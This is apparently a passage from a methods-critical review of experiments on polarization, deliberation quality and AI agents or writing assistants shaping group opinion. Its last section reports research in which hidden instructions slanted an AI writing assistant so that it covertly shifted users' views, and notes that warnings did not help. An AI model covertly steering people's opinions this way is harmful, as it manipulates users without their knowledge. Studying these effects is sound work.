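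The neighbour index reaches 1 when two opposing camps have no contact at all. Gaubert and colleagues write that a value of 1 means that everyone in the network agrees, but when everyone agrees, opinions don't vary and the correlation becomes zero divided by zero. Near-unanimity doesn't bring the index close to 1 either, as the fourth row shows. In their experiment, the network of people and AI agents finished with the lowest variance and the highest index, which they interpret as the strongest agreement between neighbours. The low variance points to agreement, but the high index means only that the remaining differences were clustered.

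Researchers who repeat such an experiment many times also have to decide how to treat runs that end in full agreement. Leaving them out removes the runs with the most consensus, and recording them as 1 groups them with runs that end in total separation. Reporting separately how many there were avoids both problems.

Clustering and polarization can move in opposite directions. Cinus and colleagues simulated software that recommends new contacts on a social network. In networks where few people initially shared their community's opinion and the communities were well connected, one recommender lowered the neighbour index by 0.03 to 0.04 but raised a polarization score by 0.13. That score compares how often random paths along the network's links stay on one side of an issue with how often they cross to the other.

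Assortativity depends on group membership as well as opinions. In the sessions that Huq and colleagues ran, two people had a tie if they were in the same chat group. Participants updated their stance in only 6.4 percent of cases, so assortativity changed mainly because people moved between groups. The score is also harder to interpret in small sessions. If nine people all join one group, assortativity is −0.125 whatever they think, because nobody has a tie to themselves. Random division into equal groups gives the same value on average. Huq and colleagues subtract each session's first-round value to remove differences in starting point, but groups that merge later can still lower the score.

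### Opinion mixing

Variance can fall because everyone moves slightly towards the middle or because people change places. Suppose five residents rate a proposal 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 before a discussion.

| Ratings afterwards, in the same order of people | Variance before | Variance after | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3.5, 2.5, 4, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

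In the first case, everyone moves halfway toward the average and the order stays the same. In the second, the final ratings are the same five numbers but different people hold them, and the resident who was the second most enthusiastic is now the least enthusiastic.

Goyal and colleagues call this reordering opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. They compare the ratings of every pair of people before and after the discussion. τ is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. In the second case, four of the ten pairs keep their order and six swap, so τ is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. A lower τ means more mixing. Many people give the same rating on a scale from 0 to 10, so Goyal and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each person's ratings, using the same number before and after the discussion.

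They applied the measure to two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, held in 32 countries, was about bullying and safety in virtual worlds. The 2023 poll, held in four countries, was about generative AI. Participants read briefings, asked experts questions and talked in small groups, where an automated moderator managed the queue of speakers.

| | 2022 poll | 2023 poll |
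|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| People in the control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Median τ after deliberation | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ in the control group | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions with more mixing after deliberation | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |
| Questions with higher variance after deliberation | 28 of 71 | 4 of 44 |

The direction is very consistent but the effect is small. About 35 percent of pairs swapped places in the control group, where nobody deliberated (τ = 0.296), and about 38 percent did so after deliberation (τ = 0.248). For the 2023 poll the figures are about 31 and 34 percent. Goyal and colleagues also report very large values of Cohen's *d* (−1.64 and −1.83), but these can't be compared with the usual ones because they divided by the variation between questions, not between people. Their significance tests also treat the questions as independent,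 although the same people answered all of them.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their opinions. But people may be tired after several sessions and answer carelessly, which would also reorder them. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the 2023 results well, because random error normally increases variance, and in that study variance fell more after deliberation than in the control group. But the control group got no briefing and heard no experts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the mixing came from the discussions.

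Mixing also doesn't measure which way a whole group moved. If an AI adviser raised every rating by two points, the variance would stay the same and τ would be 1, so only the signed change would show the shift.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Many researchers use the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) to measure how well people argue, which can't be judged from their opinions before and after a discussion. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the DQI for parliamentary debates. The index is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of ideal discussion, in which people give reasons, respect each other and look for solutions that everyone affected could accept. Coders score only the parts of a speech that are relevant to a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen.

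The original index has seven items. Its participation item records whether interruptions disturbed the speaker, which makes little sense in a text chat, so Li and colleagues replaced it with engagement. Suppose a group is discussing the new bus line and one member has objected to the cost. Another writes: "You're right that it will cost a lot. I still want it, because hospital staff finish after the last bus, and a later one would save them a taxi home. Could we run it on weekdays only for the first year?"

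| Item | Codes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 monologue; 1 responds to others | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason; 1 a reason without a complete link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2 one complete justification; 3 two or more | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0 interests of a particular group; 1 neutral; 2a the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b help for the least advantaged | 0 |
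| Respect for groups | 0 only negative remarks; 1 neither negative nor positive; 2 at least one positive remark | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | The same codes | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignores them; 1 mentions but disparages them; 2 neutral; 3 values them | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 holds to a position; 1 a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2 a compromise on the current question | 2 |

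The total is 10 out of 15 if either kind of appeal to the common good counts as 2. A bare "Just build it" gets 3 points, all from neutral codes. Oddly, the writer loses a point by naming the hospital staff who would benefit, since a neutral justification scores 1.

Li and colleagues score each message separately and average the scores over the group. If the writer had sent the same three sentences as three messages, their average would be only about 5. An AI that leads people to write fewer, longer messages could therefore raise the score without improving the arguments. This is less of a concern in their study because the number of messages per person didn't differ significantly between conditions, although message length could still differ.

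Steenbergen and colleagues score respect for counterarguments only when someone has raised a counterargument or the speaker anticipates one, but Li and colleagues give a 0 even when there is no counterargument to answer. This change is likely to lower the scores of groups whose members agree from the start, which may partly explain why such groups scored lower in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Adding up the seven items is also debatable. Steenbergen and colleagues tested the index on 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. Two of them coded the speeches independently and agreed on 91.5 percent of 504 judgements, but on only 73 percent of those about the level of justification. They left respect for others' demands out of the total because it was negatively correlated with the other items, though in only nine speeches. They recommend combining only items that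 correlate positively in the debate being studied.

The index leaves out sincerity because coders can't observe it. This matters more when AI writes some of the messages, since a writing assistant can add "you're right" to a message even if the sender doesn't agree. The index also omits humour, tone of voice and the substance of the arguments, so a well-constructed argument from a false premise can score highly. Nor does it account for people who didn't get to take part. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research has not established threshold values for high and low quality. A rise of 0.2 points may therefore be statistically significant without showing whether the discussion has become good.

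### LLMs as coders

Because scoring 10,486 messages by hand would have been slow, Li and colleagues used the LLM Gemma. They ran it three times on every message and combined the results. Group totals from the different runs had a correlation of about 0.95. This shows that the scores are stable, but they could still be wrong if Gemma made the same errors in each run.

Comparison with human raters is a better test. Three people scored each of 108 messages, and their combined scores correlated at 0.70 with Gemma's totals. By item, the correlation was 0.74 for level of justification, 0.49 for respect for counterarguments and only 0.05 for respect for groups. Gemma and the raters gave the same code for respect for groups in 73 percent of cases, but only because nearly every message gets the neutral code. The total is therefore usable as a rough measure, but conclusions about respect for groups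 would have little support.

Human judgement is also an unreliable standard. Goyal and colleagues used LLMs to code 6,232 statements from a third event, with 617 people from American colleges. Four graduate students checked 40 of the codes for whether a statement supported or opposed a proposal, and all four agreed on only 15. In 160 comparisons between the LLM and one of the students, the LLM was at least as close to the other three students' ratings in 150, but 114 of these were ties. Averaging over many statements removes much of the random error in such codes, but not the systematic error.

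Studies can also use the same name for different coding rules. Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved further towards a proposal when members voiced more support for it, especially if the supporting statements scored highly for justification. They scored justification by whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes", whereas on the DQI a conclusion backed only by an illustration counts as inferior justification. Their finding is therefore more about examples and anecdotes than complete arguments, and without a control group it can't show what caused the groups to move.

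When the same model provides the treatment and scores the outcome, its scoring errors may favour one condition and produce a spurious effect. Errors that are equally common in every condition mostly make real differences harder to detect. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Gemma both prepared people for the discussion and scored their messages. People wrote these messages themselves, but they may have picked up phrases or ways of arguing from Gemma, and Gemma may give these higher scores.

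Li and colleagues had a second model, Gemini, score every message again. The two models' group totals correlated at 0.88, which supports the scores in general but can't rule out this bias. If Gemma overrated the groups that had used the chatbot by 0.3 standard deviations, that would produce almost the whole effect of 0.31. It would account for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores, so the correlation could still be 0.88. Estimating the effect again from Gemini's scores alone would be a direct check. However, both models come from Google, and a model from another developer would be less likely to share any bias Gemma has.

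The human check is too small to settle whether the model's scores are biased. With 36 messages per condition, it could reliably detect only a bias of at least 0.66 standard deviations of the gap between human and model scores. The best use of a limited budget for human coding would be to have people score a larger sample without knowing which condition each message came from.

### Why less polarization is not always better

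The variance of opinions in a group can fall because people hear new arguments and change their minds, or because the minority gives up or falls silent. When Gaubert and colleagues mixed people and AI agents in a network that discussed whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, the variance fell from about 0.99 to 0.20 and statements against the claim disappeared. Whether this is an improvement depends on the medical evidence and on why the opposing statements disappeared, and the variance doesn't measure either. A fall was also very likely because the discussion began with 14 statements for the claim, 11 against and none neutral, which put the variance close to its maximum of 1.

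In their simulations, Cinus and colleagues distinguish questions on which they treat opposing opinions as equally valid, such as whether Britain should leave the European Union, from questions with one true answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism. A group that converges on the false answer to a factual question becomes less polarized but worse informed. For factual questions, researchers should therefore also measure how far people end up from the truth.

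Disagreement can also increase for good reasons. A vague proposal may attract general approval until people learn who would pay for it. In the 2022 deliberative poll, variance rose on 39 percent of the questions after people read balanced briefings and talked to each other, and it would be odd to count all of these increases as failures. The index of Matakos and colleagues can also score agreement as polarization, because it is zero only when everyone is neutral. A town that unanimously and firmly wanted lead removed from its drinking water would get the highest possible score.

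## Networks in which people and AI agents pass opinions to one another

Researchers can trace a change in polarization to AI most directly if they build the whole network and decide which positions go to people and which to AI agents. An early experiment that later teams built on used bots far simpler than an LLM. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of a colouring game, each played on a network of 20 players. Players chose green, orange or purple, could change colour at any time and saw only their direct neighbours' colours. The group won once no two neighbours had the same colour. Everyone's bonus shrank over time and reached zero after five minutes.

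Such a group can get stuck even when each player chooses sensibly. Every player may already have the colour that clashes least with their neighbours' colours while a clash remains somewhere in the network. To remove it, someone has to make a choice that looks wrong based on their own neighbours alone.

In 180 of the sessions, three of the 20 players were bots. A bot normally switched to the colour that was least common among its neighbours, but in some conditions it chose at random 10 or 30 percent of the time. The bots occupied the best-connected positions, the least connected ones or random ones. Each of the nine combinations of randomness and position was tested in 20 sessions, and another 30 sessions had no bots.

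People alone solved 20 of 30 networks, in a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with bots that acted at random 10 percent of the time and held the best-connected positions solved 17 of 20, in a median time of 103 seconds (*p* = 0.015). None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position differed significantly from the all-human sessions. A strict correction for nine comparisons would raise the *p*-value of 0.015 to about 0.14, although the conditions differed significantly in a joint test (*p* = 0.024). In 20 further networks, players who knew which neighbours were bots took about as long as players who didn't.

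The bots also changed how people played with each other. Bots with no randomness made the people around them more rigid, so groups stayed stuck for longer. Bots that were 30 percent random made everyone erratic. Bots that were 10 percent random made well-connected people a little more experimental and people at the edge of the network steadier. With these bots, even clashes between people with no bot next to them cleared up faster, which could not have been observed in an experiment on one person and one bot.

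Earlier experiments had also placed artificial players in human networks. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) used 24-player networks in which the artificial players gave either everything or nothing to a common pot. Shirado and Christakis (2020) later tested bots with 1,024 people in 64 networks, in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. These bots acted on the links between people, as a ranker does, by intervening in their choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent.

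### From melodies to stories

Stories and opinions have no correct solution, so groups can't be compared by how soon they reach one, as they can in a colouring game. The procedure for studying stories and opinions in networks comes from research on singing. In *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks*, people at each of 49 positions heard five melodies, chose one and sang it back for the next round. The researchers ran every network three times. They also tested two variations. In one, people sang a melody drawn at random instead of the one they had chosen. In the other, software passed on the chosen melody with artificial errors instead of the sung copy. Differences between network shapes shrank in both variations, so they seem to depend on choosing and copying together.

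In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, pass short stories through networks. Each network was a five-by-five grid, and all 25 positions started with the same story, in which a man called John thinks he has lost his key until he hears his cat playing with it behind the door. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at each position chose a nearby story and elaborated on it. One network had only people (625), one had only AI, and one was meant to be half and half. Going by the published totals, the mixed network had 254 people and about 371 AI turns, so AI did about 59 percent of the writing.

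Independent raters gave the AI-only stories 3.57 out of 5 for creativity, the human ones 2.48 and the mixed ones 2.33. Diversity, measured by how few words the stories shared, was also highest on average in the AI-only network. But it fell over the rounds in that network and rose in the mixed one, which ended up the most diverse. People kept John, the cat and the keys from the original story to the end, whereas GPT-4o increasingly wrote about dreams and the cosmos. Since all the stories started from the same original, those that stayed close to it scored as less diverse.

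Each condition had only one network, so we can't tell whether this order is typical. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, a later study with some of the same researchers, had 21 to 24 complete chains of writers per condition, and its all-AI stories were less diverse than its all-human ones. Writers in separate chains can't borrow from other chains as neighbours in a grid can borrow from each other. The contradiction may come from this difference in design, the measure of diversity or chance.

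### Red meat on a five-by-five grid

Gaubert and colleagues used the same grid to study opinions. Their question was whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, which they chose because it is engaging without being a divisive political issue. Each run worked as follows:

1. An LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 12 statements that said yes and 12 that said no. The researchers filled the upper part of the grid with 14 statements for the claim and the lower part with 11 against it.
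2. A participant took over a position and read three to five statements, namely the one already there and those directly above, below, left and right.
3. The participant had to "choose the answer this group would most likely agree with".
4. After a minute with the chosen statement on screen, the participant rewrote it to reflect what the same group would probably accept.
5. The new text replaced the old one, and the participant left. Once all 25 positions had a new statement, the next round began with new participants.

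Each network had 200 turns over eight rounds. People took every turn in the human-only network and half the turns in the mixed one, where Grok-4-Fast took the rest. The model's developer has built Grok into the social media platform X. Participants didn't know whether a person or an AI had written what they read. Afterwards, Claude coded every statement as for the claim (1), neutral (0) or against it (−1).

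| Network | Runs | Final polarization | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half Grok | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Polarization here is the variance of the codes, and it started at about 0.99 in every network. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that LLM agents may have acted as bridges between the two sides, for instance by writing statements that combined both views. They also mention that agents might add useful randomness, as the bots in the colouring game did. They call both explanations preliminary, and several features of the experiment make the bridging explanation hard to support.

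The gap between the human and the mixed network could easily be due to chance. If both vary from run to run as much as the Grok networks (a standard deviation of about 0.3), two runs of the same condition would differ by 0.25 or more over half the time. Neighbour correlation varied more between the Grok runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a gap as large as the one between 0.13 and 0.61 would appear in about four in ten such pairs.

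The mixed network's low polarization also partly reflects a one-sided shift. With no opposing statements left, every code was 0 (neutral) or 1 (supportive), so the variance couldn't exceed 0.25. A variance of 0.20 could come from 18 supportive and 7 neutral statements, or from 7 supportive and 18 neutral ones. Reporting the average code alongside the variance would distinguish the first case, where one side largely won (an average of 0.72), from the second, where most positions moved to the middle (0.28).

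The high neighbour correlation may be left over from the starting layout. If the researchers filled the grid row by row, the correlation was already about 0.89 before anyone took part. A final value of 0.61 would then mean that the mixed network had kept more of its original layout than the human one. Opinions also mix slowly on the grid, because a statement needs all eight rounds to travel from one corner to the opposite one.

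The study did not measure whether individuals changed their minds, and all 100 people in the mixed network might have kept their original beliefs. Each person took part only once, and eight different people in turn wrote the text at each position in the network, so a shift there from "against" to "neutral" is a difference between people. Participants also wrote what they thought others would accept. Someone convinced that red meat is harmless could have read four statements that it is harmful and done the task correctly by writing a fifth.

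The conditions for people and AI were also not entirely equal. When Grok revised a statement, it received the neighbouring statements again, along with instructions that described the experimental set-up. People looked at their chosen statement for a minute and then had to rely on memory. Grok may have stayed closer to its neighbours because it had better access to their words.

AI could also have shifted the network through the style of its statements. Grok cited the World Health Organization and named colorectal cancer from the first rounds, while people's early statements used "I think" and made vaguer claims. Participants who had to guess what a group would accept may well have picked the statement with an authority behind it. Giving some participants a random neighbour's text instead of the one they chose would test this, but neither Shiiku and colleagues nor Gaubert and colleagues borrowed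 this step from the singing study. If support for the claim spread only when people could choose, selection would explain the shift better than Grok's rewriting.

The best-supported finding is that the wording of the agents' instructions affects polarization. Grok-only networks ended with a polarization of 0.57 when Gaubert and colleagues asked the agents for their own opinion, against 0.36 under the original wording (21 runs each, *p* = 0.019, *d* = 0.72). The two sets of networks followed a similar course at first and diverged after the fourth round. Neighbour correlation hardly differed (0.38 and 0.33). The difference of 0.21 in polarization is nearly as large as the gap of 0.25 between the human and the mixed network, so any comparison of people with AI in such a network depends partly on how the researchers phrase the AI's task.

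### Twenty-four players and one abstract shape

In Chen and colleagues' description game, the same 24 players stay for all 40 rounds and meet each other repeatedly. Players are paired at random, and both partners describe the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces, in one English sentence without seeing the other's. They then see their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences are in meaning. The higher the score, the more they earn. Players know that a partner may be an AI but not how many AI agents there are. The agents run on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images.

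The researchers converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured consensus as the average similarity between all pairs of players in the last round. They also measured how far each player had moved towards the other side, by comparing how close the player's first and last descriptions were to the other side's average opening description.

| AI agents | People | Final similarity | Who moved further towards the other side |
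|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | The agents, though not significantly |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | The people |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | The people |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | The people |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. When there are only a few agents, they adapt to the people and help them agree. With 8 or 12 agents, neither side adapts fully and the group stays split. With 18, the people adopt the agents' way of describing the shape. The agents had two advantages. They described the shape in similar ways from the first round, presumably because they were copies of one model, and they changed their wording less than people did during the game.

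In the group with 18 agents, descriptions of triangles almost completely replaced comparisons to real things such as rabbits. An LLM rated the final descriptions from 0 to 1 for how much they compared the shape to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18. Descriptions of an action or a scene disappeared from the larger group. The rating model was from the same Qwen family as the agents, but ratings by two models from other developers showed the same differences.

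Chen and colleagues report that when a third of the players were agents, the agents contributed 60.7 percent of the final words. That number already corrects for the agents' share of the group, so equal influence per player would give 50 percent, not 33. Without the correction, the agents account for roughly 44 percent of the early uses of those words. They were still more influential than their numbers would predict, but by less than comparing 60.7 with 33.3 suggests.

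Three more groups, each with eight agents, tested what gives agents their influence. When the agents were told to stick to their own descriptions, the group agreed less, with final similarity falling by another 9.6 percent. But the agents' influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence over the words, more than doubled. When the agents were told to copy their partners, similarity didn't change significantly, and their relative influence over ideas fell by 43 percent.

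In the third test, the agents used a weaker model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. Similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73, above the level of the all-human group. Chen and colleagues explain that the weaker model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people had nothing stable to drift towards and agreed with one another instead. If that is right, better models could disrupt human agreement more, even with the same share of agents in the group, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend.

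A questionnaire afterwards showed people rounds they had played and asked whether they would adopt their partner's description. Overall, they were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In the group with 18 agents, which included only six people, they were more willing if they thought the partner was an AI. They were also less satisfied with the final description than people in the group with three agents. They may have gone along with it because almost everyone they met already used it.

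### How many groups stand behind the three regimes

Chen and colleagues recruited 127 people. The groups for the five shares of AI in the table had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people, and each of the three further tests had 16. These numbers add up to 127, so each of the eight conditions had one group.

The study's *p*-values, many below 0.001, therefore come from comparing members of one group with members of another. They can't show whether a new room with the same number of agents would end up the same way.

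The tests on content inflate the evidence by counting members instead of groups. Their test statistics match a comparison of 120 sentences with 120 others, the number that 24 players produce in the last five rounds. By then the players in each group had largely settled on one description, so the tests count repetitions of it as new evidence.

If each group counts as one observation, there are only five values, one for each share of AI. Their standard deviation is about 0.09, so the whole pattern could be noise if groups with identical membership differ by that much. If the share of AI made no difference, the two lowest values would fall on the two middle shares, 33 and 50 percent, one time in ten. The pattern is therefore suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than a probability of one in a thousand would be.

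Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, studied many separate pairs in which one partner described a tangram figure and the other had to pick it out of a grid of ten. The partners swapped roles over 50 rounds. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 percent correct, and pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56 to 99 percent. Mixed pairs improved only from 54 to about 70 percent. People compared the figures to real things, such as an ice skater, in 68 percent of descriptions, while pairs of agents did so in 5 percent and relied much more on geometry.

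These results make it more plausible that groups with similar numbers of people and agents struggle to agree, and that agents pull descriptions towards triangles and squares. But an instruction can weaken the second tendency. When Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short descriptions based on analogies, 53 percent of descriptions in the new mixed pairs compared the figure to something real, up from 24 percent in the first experiment. Accuracy improved but stayed well below that of human pairs. One such instruction might have led the group with 18 agents to talk about rabbits too, even if it had not helped the players agree.

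### The share of AI agents as an experimental variable

Hemmatian and colleagues cite the colouring experiment to support their prediction that a few well-placed agents help a group and a large share of agents harms it. But Shirado and Christakis compared only groups with no bots and groups with three, and left the share of bots to future work. Their result fits the first half of the prediction but does not show at what share agents begin to harm a group.

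A better test of how the share of AI agents affects a group needs several groups at each share. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 rooms of 20 players. Eight rooms had 5 GPT agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. The players acted as commuters and chose between two roads for 40 rounds, and a road became slower as more of them took it. A daily message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many others might switch to it. Almost all the agents then avoided that road, even though it stayed nearly empty in groups made up only of agents.

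If people in the mixed rooms had behaved as they did among themselves, the split between the roads would have been off balance by 0.11, 0.23 and 0.35 as the number of agents rose (0 is an even split, 0.5 means everyone is on one road). The actual averages were 0.07, 0.09 and 0.26, because people noticed the empty road and took it. With 15 agents in the room, journeys averaged 44 minutes for people and 80 for agents, a difference that the room's average of 71 minutes doesn't show. Similarly, if people and agents in a forum changed their opinions in opposite directions, the forum's average opinion might not show it.

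Imbalance rose with the share of agents in all eight blocks of three rooms. If imbalance were equally likely to rise or fall in each block, this would happen by chance one time in 256, the smallest *p*-value possible with eight blocks. But some blocks shared recruitment periods, and people who sign up on the same evening may have something in common, so these blocks may not be independent. Combining such blocks into single units raises the *p*-value to 0.06 or 0.25, depending on how broadly the researchers group them.

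The size of the minority needed to shift a group also depends on the model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested how large a committed minority has to be to overturn a naming convention in groups made up only of AI agents. In human groups, it takes about 25 percent. Groups running on two of the models switched at 20 percent, while those running on five others needed 30 percent or more. With two more models, groups kept their convention at every share tested, and with another two they never formed one. The boundaries that Chen and colleagues found for one model at 12.5, 33 and 75 percent are therefore unlikely to hold for others.

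Where people and AI agents sit in a network can matter as much as how many of each there are. In the writing chains of *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, stories planned by a person were more diverse than those from an all-AI chain and just as creative, even though AI did all the later writing and revising. Having a person revise also raised diversity but lowered creativity, while having a person write the draft or review it made much less difference to diversity. The colouring bots helped only in the best-connected positions. An experiment that varies the share of AI therefore needs to fix or randomise the agents' positions to separate the effect of share from that of position.

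### What a follow-up would need

In the grid, participants have no reputations or relationships and take only one turn, so what spreads through the network depends only on which texts they choose and how they rewrite them. The description game adds memory and repeated contact, and it shows who gives way to whom. But its players earn money by agreeing. Residents arguing over a bus line have no such reason to converge, and many would rather lose the vote than adopt the other side's words. Neither design can show how quickly opinions converge when people care about being right.

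Repeated runs are the most urgent need. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3, Gaubert and colleagues would need about 23 runs each of the human and the mixed network to detect a true gap of 0.25 in polarization with 80 percent power, which would take 6,900 people for one question. They plan to run 100 or more AI-only networks, which would measure how Grok behaves on its own but not how much human networks vary.

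Testing several topics would show whether AI agents reduce disagreement or just spread the model's own answer. On red meat, the mixed network moved towards the claim that Grok's statements supported by citing the World Health Organization. A team could choose some questions on which the model usually says yes, some on which it says no, and some on which it gives mixed answers. Polarization should fall on all of them if the agents reduce disagreement, but if they spread the model's answer, opinions should shift in whichever direction the model leans. The study by Chen and colleagues has a similar problem because it used one tangram shape throughout.

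The study of commuters shows that results from one model may not apply to others. The same warning that led GPT agents to converge on one road also made Claude and Gemini agents more likely to avoid the recommended road, but they never converged on a single one. Experiments with groups that combine several models would be closer to a real platform, and would also test whether agents are influential mainly because they are copies of each other.

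Real networks have clusters, a few very well-connected people and ties that break. A grid has none of these, nor does random pairing, in which any player can meet any other. The modular network in the singing study could be a practical intermediate step. It had the same number of positions and the same four neighbours per position as the study's random network, but the average route between two positions was about twice as long (5.9 steps against 2.8). Each participant had the same task in both, so any difference in outcome came from the network's shape. The same comparison, using opinions instead of singing, could show whether AI agents in one cluster affect people in the next.

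Finally, researchers need to ask people privately what they think, before they see any statement and again afterwards. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) does this with people who join a simulated platform full of LLM agents. In an opinion grid, the two surveys would show whether members of the network had changed their minds or only learned what to say. Asking again some weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

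Repeating the experiment takes far fewer people if participants stay for the whole session. Eight groups at each of the five shares of AI that Chen and colleagues used would take 632 people, about as many as two runs each of the human and mixed grids. If final similarity has a standard deviation of 0.09 across groups with the same membership, eight groups per share could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13, which is less than the drop of 0.16 between the all-human group and the one with eight agents.

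## AI that writes or edits the messages people send each other

In the networks described above, AI agents wrote their own statements. A writing assistant has less control over what is said, because a person decides what to send. But this is a weak safeguard, since people rarely change the AI wording they accept, and a slanted assistant can alter the writer's views as well as the text.

### Slanted suggestions

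*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) gave the first experimental demonstration that a slanted writing assistant can affect its users' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to continue whatever opinion the writer had already expressed. An ordinary assistant may therefore well have less effect than this deliberately slanted one.

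A separate panel of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side, and the average opinion in their posts differed from the control group's by half a standard deviation. Their own views moved less, so anyone reading the forum would have seen a bigger change of opinion than the writers had undergone. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 percent of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved people the other way (*d* = 0.19).

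Laziness only partly explains why participants wrote more in line with the assistant. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any of its suggestions and took 11.5 percent entirely from GPT-3. The effect also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on the post (*d* = 0.34), though that comparison isn't randomised because they chose how long to take.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Random assignment still let them estimate the average effect, but not identify whose opinions changed. They asked participants afterwards what they used to think, but those answers had also shifted, by 0.14 standard deviations. The control group had no assistant, so comparisons with it combine the effect of the slant with the effect of using an assistant. Comparing the two groups with slanted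 assistants avoids this, and their survey answers differed by about 0.4 standard deviations.

Few people noticed the slant. Thirty percent of those whose views the assistant contradicted said its suggestions were not balanced, compared with 10 percent of those whose views it supported.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by replaying 19 people's writing sessions to them, keystroke by keystroke, and asking what they had been thinking. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked out what to say, so they judged the suggested idea and then built on it. They still felt in control because they could have edited anything. In the logs of 1,291 sessions, writers who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to cover it, even after the researchers accounted for text taken directly from the assistant. This finding is less secure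 than the effect of the slant, because the assistant continues what people have begun. A suggestion about cyberbullying, for example, may appear because the writer was already going to discuss it.

Later experiments extended the result to more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write short essays on such issues across two experiments. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci says the spread of autocomplete into email and social media prompted the work. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people without one. The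 shift also appeared among those who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading a suggestion may be enough to change opinions. This group was self-selected, but people who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more than average, which should make a shift towards its position harder to find.

### Warnings

To counter the bias, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried warning people about it before the task and telling them about it afterwards. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

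Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested whether warnings change how often writers edit AI text or prefer it to their own. The 669 writers composed a paragraph on a political proposal and then received an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. Some first had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a notice, writers edited 23 percent of the AI texts and preferred the AI text to their own in 58 percent of cases. None of the notices changed either figure significantly. With four conditions and three texts per writer, the experiment rules out a large benefit from such notices, but it could easily have missed a small one, such as a rise in editing from 23 to 28 percent.

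Both teams tested general warnings. Neither result shows what would happen if the software marked the exact sentence whose meaning had changed.

### Politer messages between opponents

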